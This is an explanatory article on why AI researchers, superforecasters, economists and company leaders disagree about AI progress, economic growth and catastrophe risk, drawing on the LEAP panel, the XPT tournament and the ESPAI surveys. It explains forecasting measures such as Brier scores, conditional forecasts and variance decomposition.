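# Why researchers, forecasters and entrepreneurs disagree about what AI can do

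## The groups, the questions and the rival explanations

People who study, forecast, use and sell artificial intelligence (AI) disagree widely about what it can do and where it is heading. Since the launch of ChatGPT in 2022, economists and AI researchers have published forecasts that AI will add anywhere from 0.1% to 30% to annual growth over the next decade, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) describes the reasoning behind both the low and the high forecasts. The economist Daron Acemoglu adds up the tasks that firms can realistically hand to AI in the near term and gets about 0.07 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year. Other economists model an AI that automates research as well as production, which makes growth self-reinforcing.

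Three projects supply much of the evidence about who believes what. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) repeatedly polls researchers who have published at leading AI conferences. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought experts and skilled forecasters together in 2022 to argue about global risks. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran that tournament, began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025 and asks its members new questions every month. They include over 330 computer scientists, industry staff, economists and policy specialists, plus 60 skilled forecasters, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

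### Who is disagreeing

ML researchers publish on or work in machine learning, the technique behind current AI, in which a program adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs fit its training data. They know the systems best, including how a model learned what it can do, where it fails and which fixes colleagues are already trying. Those at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, also see new systems before outsiders do.

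A superforecaster is a generalist with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Karger and colleagues apply the label to people who finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, or who excelled on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. The questions in both were mainly about geopolitics and mostly covered short periods. Superforecasters are strongest at using base rates, or how often events of a given kind have happened before. Their accuracy in the tournament persisted over several years, so luck is unlikely to explain it. It is too early to know whether that accuracy extends to questions about 2050.

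A domain expert is a specialist in the field a question is about, such as a virologist on pandemics, a mathematician on proofs or an economist on growth. Domain experts know details of the work that a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks used to score AI systems) may leave out. A radiologist, for example, knows which part of the job takes the most time and which mistakes hurt patients.

The word "expert" can mislead. The "AI experts" in the study by Karger and colleagues are 27 people from industry and 25 from policy organisations. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster whose account of the XPT appears in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, did not notice anyone with substantial machine learning expertise among the experts he dealt with. However, he met only a small fraction of the 169 participants.

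Company leaders are founders and chief executives who build, sell or buy AI. They know who pays, who cancels and what a client will trust a machine to do. Their predictions often come without a probability or any rule for judging them. Karger and colleagues draw on an essay and press coverage for the views of Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, while their industry sample consists of research and engineering staff. So survey results for "industry" usually reflect the views of employees rather than company leaders.

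The groups overlap. Amodei published machine-learning research before he co-founded Anthropic. Of the 69 economists in the study, 24 came from a pool of economists who work on AI. McCluskey thought he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he met in the tournament. The survey's designers choose which group to put such people in, and a different choice would shift the averages.

### Four questions that people run together

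"How good is AI?" can mean at least four things: what AI can do today, what it will be able to do by some date, how it will affect the economy, and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. Answering one of these questions tells us little about the next.

*AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and then quickly surpasses human ability. *AI as Normal Technology* expects AI to spread gradually, as electricity did. In 2025, writers from both camps published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They had spent two days at a workshop looking for strongly held disagreements about the near term and, to their surprise, found none. Both camps held that benchmark scores overstate practical usefulness, and that alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend, remained unsolved for existing systems.

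The two groups disagree about the longer term. The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for "strong AGI", an AI that does virtually everything people can do at least as well as the best of them. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, of *AI as Normal Technology*, expected that humans would still outperform the best AIs in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. The *AI 2027* authors foresaw a radical break in the economy, while Kapoor and Narayanan foresaw year-on-year gains like those from earlier technologies. On danger, Kapoor and Narayanan thought controls other than alignment would help manage AI's impacts, while the *AI 2027* authors expected those controls to fail against increasingly superhuman systems.

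Public debate often compares one group's answer to the first question with another group's answer to the fourth. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), most people find AI only modestly useful, while many who build it or use it obsessively fear it could destroy humanity. One person could hold both opinions without contradiction.

Karger and colleagues designed their survey to separate the second question from the third. They described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and told respondents that these covered capabilities, not adoption. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. A capability counted only if an AI could deliver it as cheaply and reliably as people do. Respondents first said how likely each scenario was, then forecast the economy within each. Their answers show whether an economist who predicts ordinary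 growth doubts that AI will advance or doubts that the advances will matter.

### The forecasting terms

A median forecast is the middle answer when all the answers are ranked. One extreme guess can't move it much, but it doesn't show how widely the answers vary. The median economist in the study gave the slow scenario a 38% chance, while a quarter of economists said 17% or less and another quarter said 60% or more. On the same question, superforecasters averaged 45% and economists averaged 39%. That gap of about 6 points is much smaller than the 43-point range among the middle half of economists.

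A forecasting question resolves when its answer is settled under a stated rule. In spring 2026 LEAP asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the rule. The AI must be commercially available and must beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The question resolves "yes" when more than half of LEAP's panelists agree that such a system exists.

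Rules of this kind can mislead readers of a survey, and at first they misled LEAP's organisers. An early question asked what share of panelists would pick each progress scenario as the best match in 2030, but the organisers reported the answers as probabilities, which are different. If everyone were sure that exactly 23 panelists in 100 would choose "rapid", the average answer would be 23%, but the chance of a majority for "rapid" would be zero. The discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* shows that the institute revised its wording after critics pointed this out.

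A conditional forecast gives a probability or date assuming that something else happens. LEAP's median expert put an 80% chance on AGI before 2100 and, assuming it arrives, gave 2050 as the middle date. A headline such as "experts expect AGI by 2050" leaves out that assumption. Someone who made exactly these two forecasts would think AGI by 2050 only 40% likely (0.8 × 0.5). Without assuming that AGI arrives, they would put the date for even odds later in the 2050s.

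Conditional forecasts also help show where people disagree. The median superforecaster in the XPT put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. When the group was later asked to assume AGI by 2070, the median was 1%. Doubt about whether AGI would arrive therefore explained part of the low figure, but superforecasters still thought extinction very unlikely when they assumed it would.

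Calibration means that stated probabilities match how often events happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Calibration alone has limited value, because someone who forecasts the yearly average chance of rain every day will be well calibrated but won't help anyone choose a day for a picnic.

The Brier score rewards calibration and boldness together. It is the squared distance between the probability $p$ and the outcome $o$, where $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

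$$B = (p - o)^2$$

Lower is better. Suppose Ana gives 90% to some AI system passing a test by December and Ben gives 60%. If it passes, Ana scores $(0.9-1)^2 = 0.01$ and Ben 0.16. If it fails, Ana scores 0.81 and Ben 0.36. Answering 50% to everything earns 0.25 every time. (Some tournaments add the squared error for "no" as well, which doubles every score on a yes-or-no question and leaves the ranking alone.)

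Forecasters do best under this rule by reporting what they believe. If Ana truly believes 70% and announces $q$, her expected score is

$$0.7(1-q)^2 + 0.3q^2 = (q-0.7)^2 + 0.21$$

which is smallest at $q = 0.7$. Puffing the forecast up to 90% costs her 0.04 on average. Fame or a share price may repay her for that, and the Brier score will not.

Scoring forecasts does little to settle disagreements about rare disasters. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), domain experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while superforecasters put it at roughly 0.4%. If humanity survives to 2100, their Brier scores on this question will be 0.0009 and 0.000016, too close to establish which group judged better.

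### Five explanations and what each predicts

The simplest explanation is that people use the same word to mean different things. "Strong AGI" in the joint statement must match top humans at learning and coordination. LEAP's AGI has to beat a 90th-percentile professional within a cost limit. The XPT left it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom to judge whether AGI exists. One person could give a different date for each without contradiction. If definitions are the cause, specifying the wording should remove the disagreement, but it is hard to do this completely. Karger and colleagues warn that even with their long scenario descriptions, two people who chose "rapid" may have pictured different machines.

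Information asymmetry means that one group has relevant evidence the other lacks. If that explains the disagreement, sharing the evidence should end it, provided the other group takes it in. McCluskey reported that many superforecasters suspected AI progress was hype and that he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. Such a failed exchange does not refute the explanation. Engineers also don't hold all the useful evidence, since a forecaster may know far more than they do about how earlier technologies disappointed their promoters.

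A selection effect comes from who joined a group or answered the survey, rather than from what members learned after joining. People who expect AI to change everything have a reason to work on it. If selection explains their views, tracking them from before they join should show that their forecasts were already unusual on the first day. Selection also happens when people decide whether to answer a survey. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 completed a survey that took eight hours on average. The researchers reweighted the economists by experience and continent, but this cannot correct for unmeasured traits such as fascination with AI.

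Incentives are what a person gains from giving a particular answer, such as money, standing, a grant or less conflict at work. If incentives shape people's answers, changing the reward should change what they say. This is hard to test with forecasts of extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect a reward for a correct one. The XPT's organisers partly addressed this by paying for persuasive arguments, for accuracy on intermediate events and for correct guesses about what other participants would say.

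The last explanation is starting assumptions, the beliefs people use to interpret the evidence. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, calls its biggest disagreement with the other camp "paradigmatic" in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years, and thinks this will make present arguments about what AI cannot do obsolete. Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, warns that it is hard to understand one worldview when committed to another. A disagreement of this kind should persist when people use the same wording, see the same evidence and are rewarded differently, and when their views before joining their group are taken into account. But a disagreement with another cause would also persist if these four tests were too weak to detect that cause.

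### Why group medians cannot decide between them

Imagine an engineer at a frontier lab who expects AGI in 2032, while the median outsider says 2047. The engineer has watched unreleased models work. The engineer also took the job because AI already seemed the most important thing in the world, and owns shares that will be worth more if investors agree. All three facts point towards an early date. Call the years that each contributes $i$ for information, $s$ for selection and $r$ for reward. Even if definitions and starting assumptions contribute nothing and the parts simply add up, all the comparison yields is

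$$i + s + r = 15$$

The 15-year gap between the engineer and outsiders could consist of 12 years from information, two from selection and one from reward, or of one from information, two from selection and 12 from reward. In the first case outsiders should move most of the way towards the engineer's view, and in the second they should hardly move at all. The same ambiguity applies to real surveys. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of Anthropic staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

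A small gap between groups is also hard to interpret, because the causes of disagreement can push forecasts in opposite directions. In spring 2026, LEAP's superforecasters gave a median date of 2047 for AGI, three years earlier than the experts. The two groups may really agree, or their differences in evidence and caution may happen to cancel out.

Separating the effects of selection, information and reward requires observing the same people under changed conditions. A forecast the engineer made the year before taking the job would help measure selection. Showing the internal results to an outsider who owns no shares would help measure the effect of information. Asking the engineer again after they had sold their shares but kept the same access to the models would help measure the effect of reward. Even then, the three effects may not simply add together, because someone who joined a lab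 expecting fast progress may read an ambiguous result as more of it.

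## How large the gaps are and what they are about

LEAP is the fullest source on how much the groups disagree, because it asks experts, superforecasters and the public the same questions and surveys the same people every month.

### Who sits on the panel

For *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. They looked for experts whom a policymaker would be likely to consult, and recruited 76 computer scientists, 76 industry staff, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists.

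The computer scientists were mainly the most-cited researchers in AI and people who had written top-rated conference papers. The organisers looked for economists among people who had written about AI and technology, speakers and guests at AI conferences, and members of a standing panel of leading US economists. They found industry staff through contributions to large models or jobs at heavily funded AI companies, and policy specialists at think tanks such as Brookings and RAND. Experts could also recommend colleagues, which led to 172 more invitations. The organisers sorted people by their current job, so an academic who had moved to an AI company counted as industry. Only 20 of the 76 industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

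The superforecasters came from Good Judgment Inc., a company that keeps a list of highly accurate forecasters. For the public sample, the organisers made an extra effort to find Republicans over 50 and people who had not gone beyond high school, then weighted the answers to match the US population. The sample was still unusually engaged, because most of its members had taken part in earlier, demanding projects run by the same institute.

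People with ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good, made up 14% of the invited experts and 28% of those who answered. Staff of the top AI labs made up 18% of the invited experts and 8% of those who answered. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for both imbalances, and their main results barely changed.

Each survey has five or six questions. Experts receive about $167 for completing one, superforecasters about $83 and members of the public $8, plus prizes for accuracy and for well-argued written reasons. In the first three surveys, the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each, the median expert 44 and the median member of the public 29.

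Panelists give a probability for an event and usually three numbers for a quantity. In 2025, for example, the median expert answered 9%, 18% and 28% for the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030. Those answers mean a one-in-four chance that the true share is below 9%, an even chance that it is below 18%, and a one-in-four chance that it is above 28%.

### The first surveys

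LEAP's first three surveys offer little support for the popular view that economists are the sceptics and AI company staff the enthusiasts. Murphy and colleagues compared all six pairings of four expert groups on 68 forecasts in which a higher or lower number clearly meant more AI progress. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. The groups are small enough for a test to miss a moderate difference, so a modest gap between economists and engineers could still exist, but a large and general one is unlikely.

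Superforecasters' and experts' forecasts were also close. They were statistically indistinguishable in 69% of cases, while superforecasters expected less progress in 26% and more in 4%. The two groups gave similar answers about AI-assisted work. They differed widely on driverless cars, which provided 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. The median expert expected 20% in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected 8%. Superforecasters were more optimistic about new medicines. They thought drugs discovered with AI would bring in 45% of the revenue from recently approved US drugs in 2040, while experts said 25%.

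The public expected less progress than experts in 71% of the forecasts and more in 21%. The median member of the public thought AI would assist 10% of work hours in 2030, compared with the experts' 18%. But the contrast between 71% for the public and 26% for superforecasters exaggerates how much further the public is from the experts, because a test on 1,400 people picks up differences that a test on 60 misses. Murphy and colleagues also report a measure that does not grow with sample size. Ignoring ties, a randomly chosen expert predicts more progress than a randomly chosen member of the public in about 58% of pairs, and more than a randomly chosen superforecaster in about 55%.

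Heads of AI companies disagree with the panel much more. In January 2025 Amodei said that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things. Altman expected AGI during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. In August Elon Musk, who leads xAI, agreed with a user who wrote that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030. That summer the average LEAP expert expected only 23% of the panel to conclude in 2030 that progress had been rapid (a forecast of votes, not a probability). The median expert still expected white-collar employment to grow by the end of 2030, though by 2%, well below the 6.8% that the recent trend implied.

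Murphy and colleagues concede that they cannot compare such remarks directly with LEAP's questions. They also chose the quotations to illustrate aggressive predictions, so these are at the extreme of what leaders say. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was more cautious. In August 2025 he said AGI was five to ten years away, possibly closer to five.

### The spread inside each group

Experts' disagreements with each other are much larger than most of the gaps between experts and other groups. A quarter of experts thought AI would assist 9% of work hours or less in 2030, and another quarter said 30% or more. That 21-point gap is more than twice the gap between the median expert and the median member of the public. Experts also disagreed about whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter put the chance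 at 30% or less, and another quarter put it at 81% or more. In their written reasons, one expert saw "wide consensus on the rapid evolution of AI" while another called the rapid scenario "unhinged".

Some of this spread is disagreement and some is doubt that individual experts express about their own forecasts. Murphy and colleagues separate the two with a standard identity, the law of total variance. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. If $X$ is the outcome and $i$ is the forecaster, then

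$$\text{Var}(X) = \text{E}[\text{Var}(X \mid i)] + \text{Var}(\text{E}[X \mid i])$$

The first term on the right is the average width of each person's own range, and the second is how far apart people's expected values are. Across all the questions that allowed a range, the first term made up 49% of the total and the second 51%. So if every expert moved to the same expected value but kept the same width of range, about half the variance would remain.

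### What had changed by 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a survey from November and December 2025. Experts and superforecasters again gave similar forecasts, and where they differed, experts still tended to expect more progress. The gaps were sometimes tiny. For the world's largest data centres, experts expected a capacity of 92 gigawatts in 2030 and superforecasters expected 86, a difference that was not statistically significant.

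On two questions in the spring 2026 survey, superforecasters expected faster AI progress than experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute based one of them on the time horizon, a measure from the AI evaluator METR. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The institute asked when a model would reach a time horizon of at least eight hours at 80% success. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

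The three groups hardly differed about the months just ahead. Superforecasters predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be 3.5 hours, experts 3.4 and the public 3 (METR measured a model at just over three hours while the survey was still open). Getting from there to eight hours takes between one and one and a half doublings. Superforecasters' median forecasts imply that this will take about two years, experts' about four and the public's about eleven. The groups therefore disagreed about how long the recent pace would last.

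The other question was about AGI, which under LEAP's rule must outperform 90th-percentile professionals as they were in 2025. People who later get better at their work with AI's help therefore don't make the standard harder to meet. Both groups thought AGI was 80% likely to arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, superforecasters gave a median date of 2047 and experts 2050. That three-year gap is small compared with the median expert's own uncertainty, which ran from a 25% chance by 2039 to a 75% chance by 2065.

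LEAP had not asked either question before, so nobody knows how the same superforecasters would have answered a year earlier. Answers to the one question that the organisers repeated show superforecasters catching up with experts without passing them. That question uses the writer Nate Silver's scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, a "technology of the decade". Electricity is at level 8, for the century, and agriculture is at level 9, for the millennium. Level 10 covers changes as large as the rise of humans. The scale is roughly logarithmic, so each level represents a multiple of the impact of the level below. Panelists assigned probabilities to the levels that AI might reach by 2040, and the institute computed each person's average level.

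| People who answered both times | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17, while the gap between experts and the public grew. Superforecasters most often gave their highest probability to "technology of the decade" in 2025 and to "technology of the century" nine months later.

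The institute followed the same people, so a change in who answered cannot explain these shifts. The averages hide movement in both directions, since 15% of participants raised their estimate by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by more than one level. New models released in those nine months may have caused the convergence, but superforecasters may also have raised their estimates after seeing that experts were above them, because the institute publishes each survey's results.

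### Forecasts of catastrophe

In May and June 2026 the organisers asked how likely it was that an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster put the chance at 70%, the median expert at 62% and the median member of the public at 35%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Forecasters were mostly thinking of cyberattacks and of errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

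Superforecasters had seemed less worried than domain experts in the XPT, where they gave human extinction from AI a much lower probability. The answers are compatible, because a forecaster can think a deadly accident likely and human extinction very unlikely.

The organisers also asked about a far more extreme outcome, a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Experts gave separate estimates for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. With slow progress, the median expert put the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. With rapid progress, the estimates rose to 1%, 5% and 10%, about 12 times as high for 2030 and five times as high for the later dates. Experts also estimated the chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause. The median expert attributed about 30% of that risk to AI with slow progress and about two-thirds with rapid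 progress.

Optimists and pessimists both wrote that speed is dangerous because it leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a tenth of humanity died.

Two people could accept all these conditional figures and still give very different estimates of the overall risk, because one expects rapid progress and the other expects slow progress. They could also agree on the odds of rapid progress but disagree about how deadly it would be. A single overall figure mixes these two disagreements. Forecasts of economic growth have the same problem, and researchers have tried to measure the two parts of the disagreement in those forecasts.

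### What the groups expect for the economy

Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents forecast the US economy for 2030 and 2050, both within each scenario of AI progress and overall.

Even in the slow-progress scenario, AI handles half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses all freelance software engineers, customer service agents and paralegals, and robots can help in any home or factory. The average economist gave the rapid scenario a 14% probability, the average superforecaster 12.6% and the average member of the public 18.1%.

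The table gives median forecasts of annual US gross domestic product (GDP) growth, in per cent, averaged over the five years up to each date.

| Group | 2030, overall | 2030, if rapid | 2050, overall | 2050, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| AI specialists | 2.5 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Public | 2.4 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 4.5 |

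The groups nearly agree in the first column, but in the last column AI specialists are 1.8 points above economists. At the economists' 3.5% a year, an economy doubles in about 20 years, and at the AI specialists' 5.3%, it doubles in about 13. The two groups gave rapid progress similar odds, with the middle half of AI specialists putting it between 5% and 20% and the middle half of economists between 7% and 20%, so their disagreement was about how similar AI would affect the economy.

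In the rapid-progress scenario, AI specialists forecast 8% unemployment in 2050, and economists forecast 6%. Superforecasters expected AI to assist 33% of work hours by then, while economists expected 62%. Yet superforecasters expected slightly higher growth than economists did.

Economists who expected capable AI but ordinary growth most often gave delay as the reason. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity, and these economists expected the same of AI. Others cited shortages of energy and chips, or expected an ageing population and trade wars to offset the gains.

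The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a later LEAP survey, from June and July 2026. The median expert forecast 5% growth in advanced economies in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, which is close to the AI specialists' figure, and saw a one-in-ten chance of growth of 10% or more. No group's median in either survey comes near the roughly 30% annual growth that some economists have discussed.

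### Two ways to disagree about one number

An invented pair of forecasters shows how the odds of rapid progress and its effects combine. A and B both expect 2% growth if progress is not rapid. A gives rapid progress a 20% chance and expects 4% growth if it happens. B gives it 60% and expects 10%. Their overall forecasts are

$$A: \; 0.2 \times 4 + 0.8 \times 2 = 2.4$$

$$B: \; 0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 2 = 6.8$$

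The gap between A's and B's growth forecasts is 4.4 percentage points. Suppose B persuades A that rapid progress has a 60% chance, but A still expects it to bring 4% growth. A's forecast becomes $0.6 \times 4 + 0.4 \times 2 = 3.2$, a rise of 0.8 points. Suppose instead that B persuades A that rapid progress would bring 10% growth, but A still gives it a 20% chance. A's forecast becomes $0.2 \times 10 + 0.8 \times 2 = 3.6$, a rise of 1.2 points. The two changes add up to 2.0 points, which leaves 2.4 points of the gap unexplained.

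Drawing each forecast as a rectangle shows where the rest comes from. The width is the probability of rapid progress, the height is the extra growth that rapid progress would bring, and the area is what the forecaster adds to the basic 2%. A's rectangle is 0.2 wide and 2 high, and B's is 0.6 wide and 8 high. Widening A's rectangle to match B's adds a strip of $0.4 \times 2 = 0.8$, and raising it adds a strip of $0.2 \times 6 = 1.2$. Only making both changes fills the corner between the strips, which adds another $0.4 \times 6 = 2.4$. The additional 40 points of probability add much more to the forecast of someone who already believes rapid progress would bring 10% growth.

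The split also depends on whose forecast is the starting point. B's forecast falls by 3.2 points if B adopts only A's probability, and by 3.6 if B adopts only A's growth figure. Either change closes most of the gap because it also removes the part that arises only when both figures differ. There is therefore no single correct way to divide their disagreement between AI and economics. One reasonable convention is to average the results from the two starting points, which attributes 2.0 points to the probability and 2.4 to the growth figure.

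### Splitting the economists' disagreement

Karger and colleagues faced the same problem with dozens of economists, who each gave a central forecast and a range of outcomes. They used variance, and the calculation for growth in 2030 follows.

They begin by fitting a bell curve to each economist's answers, once for the overall forecast and once for the rapid scenario. They had not collected full ranges for slow and moderate progress, so they merge those two scenarios and work out what each economist must believe about them. If $p$ is the chance of rapid progress and $m$ stands for expected growth, then

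$$m_{\text{other}} = \frac{m_{\text{overall}} - p \, m_{\text{rapid}}}{1 - p}$$

An economist who gives rapid progress a 14% chance, and expects 3.3% growth if it happens and 2.5% overall, must expect about 2.4% if progress is not rapid. The variance for that case can be calculated in a similar way. Some people's answers imply a negative variance, which is impossible, so Karger and colleagues removed them. This removed between 11% and 21% of the economists' distributions, depending on the question and the date.

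The next step pools all the economists' forecasts. Each draw from the pool picks a scenario by the group's odds, then an economist, with a better chance for those who thought that scenario likely, and then a growth rate from that economist's curve. Over many draws, the growth rates have a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of about 1.5 percentage points.

Finally, they apply the law of total variance twice. The first application separates variation within scenarios from variation between scenarios. The second splits each of those into each forecaster's own uncertainty and disagreement between forecasters.

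| What varies | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own doubt about growth in a given scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth in a given scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own doubt about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

More than four-fifths of the variance in the growth forecasts comes from each economist's own uncertainty. Karger and colleagues set that part aside to find out what economists disagree with each other about. Disagreement over what AI of a given ability would do to growth accounts for 16.1% of the variance, while disagreement over how fast AI will improve accounts for only 0.3%. The standard deviations are about 0.6 and less than 0.1 percentage points of growth, respectively. The pattern holds for the other outcomes. For the share of adults in the labour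 force in 2050, the corresponding shares of variance are 39.7% and 0.2%.

Economists disagree about how likely rapid AI progress is, despite the 0.3% figure. A quarter of them gave it a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. Their rectangles differ a good deal in width, but they are low. This disagreement hardly affects their growth forecasts because they expect even rapid progress to have a modest effect by 2030. If rapid progress adds only about 0.9 points to growth that year, raising its probability from 6.7% to 20% changes the overall forecast by roughly 0.12 points. For B, who expects 8 extra points, the same increase would change the forecast by more than a full point.

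Karger and colleagues present their result as evidence against the economist Tom Cunningham, who concluded in 2025 that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". It is good evidence about the economists they surveyed, but weaker evidence about a disagreement between one of those economists and a founder who expects explosive growth, since hardly any such founders took part. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may have missed the most extreme beliefs about rapid progress. A founder like that would have a tall rectangle as well as a wide one, and the corner could be the largest part of the gap.

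Two further comparisons support their reading. Economists who assigned rapid progress an above-median probability forecast only slightly higher growth than the rest, and the two groups' forecasts overlapped heavily. LEAP panelists who answered in February 2026 thought rapid progress was more likely than this study's respondents did, but their economic forecasts were much the same.

The method can still count a disagreement about AI as one about economics. Two economists may both assume the rapid scenario while one imagines AI that barely meets the description and the other AI far beyond it. The resulting difference in their growth forecasts is counted in the 16.1% attributed to economics. Karger and colleagues think this effect is small, because people who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robotics.

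The forecasts for 2050 are more vulnerable to this problem because the scenarios describe what AI can do at the end of 2030. Two economists who agree about 2030 may expect very different AI by 2050, and the calculation counts any resulting difference in their forecasts as disagreement about the economy.

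## Different definitions and different wordings

Economists who read the same scenario but picture different machines will give different forecasts even if they agree about economics. Many people suspect that something similar explains most of the wider dispute about AI. They argue that people attach different tests to phrases such as "can do", "human-level" and "AGI", and that those with easier tests give earlier dates. On this view, most of the disagreement would disappear if everyone used the same test.

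People use different tests. LEAP's AGI has to outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, instead forecast a "superhuman AI researcher", which arrives roughly when a company would rather rely on AI with no human researchers than employ the world's best researchers without any AI. A company could prefer the AI while people were still better at some parts of research, and while lawyers and architects were still better at their own jobs. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expect the AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI down. Someone could accept that date and consistently expect LEAP's AGI in 2050.

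Answers also change with the test, but by far more than the tests differ. This weakens the argument, which assumes that people have a settled view of the future and only label it differently. The argument's final step, that people who use the same test will agree, mostly fails.

### The survey of AI researchers

The clearest evidence about wording comes from ESPAI, because its organisers gave different versions of a question to random subsets of the same population. Because the subsets were random, a large difference in their answers must come from the questions.

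Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led four rounds of the survey, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the middle two. In 2022 they received answers from 738 people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. In October 2023 they added three conferences and a journal, and 2,778 people answered. Researchers from the added venues held much the same opinions as the others, so the wider sample does not explain why forecasts changed between the rounds.

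The organisers have kept almost all the questions identical since 2016, so the rounds are comparable. Another team ran a follow-up in 2019 but reworded many questions, as AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) points out, so the 2019 results do not belong on the same trend line. The 2023 answers are now three years old and a poor guide to what researchers expect today, but they still show how much wording matters.

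Part of the survey covered 39 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment website from scratch. Each respondent saw four of them, which gave about 250 estimates per task. In 2023 researchers thought 33 of the 39 had at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years. For the tasks that also appeared in 2022, the date by which researchers gave even odds of feasibility had moved one year earlier on average, a much smaller shift than in their dates for AI to outperform people at everything.

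### Every task or every occupation

Grace and colleagues described that larger milestone in two ways. Some respondents read about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when machines working without human help can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others read about "full automation of labor", which exists when, for any occupation, someone could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. In both definitions, the researchers asked respondents to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to think about what is feasible rather than what people will adopt.

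The table shows the year by which researchers saw a 50% chance of each.

| Round | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

These dates seem to be in the wrong order. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, and fitting those tasks together is itself a task. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to name an occupation that they could not do. Let $T$ be the year in which machines can do every task and $O$ the year in which they can do every occupation. If the first achievement brings the second with it, then $O \le T$, and for any year $y$

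$$P(O \le y) \ge P(T \le y)$$

Anyone who sees a 50% chance that AI will be able to do every task by 2047 should therefore see at least a 50% chance that it will be able to do every occupation by then. Researchers as a group put the 50% date for occupations 69 years later. Their answers are inconsistent as a group, but individual researchers may not have contradicted themselves, because the two dates come from different subsets of respondents.

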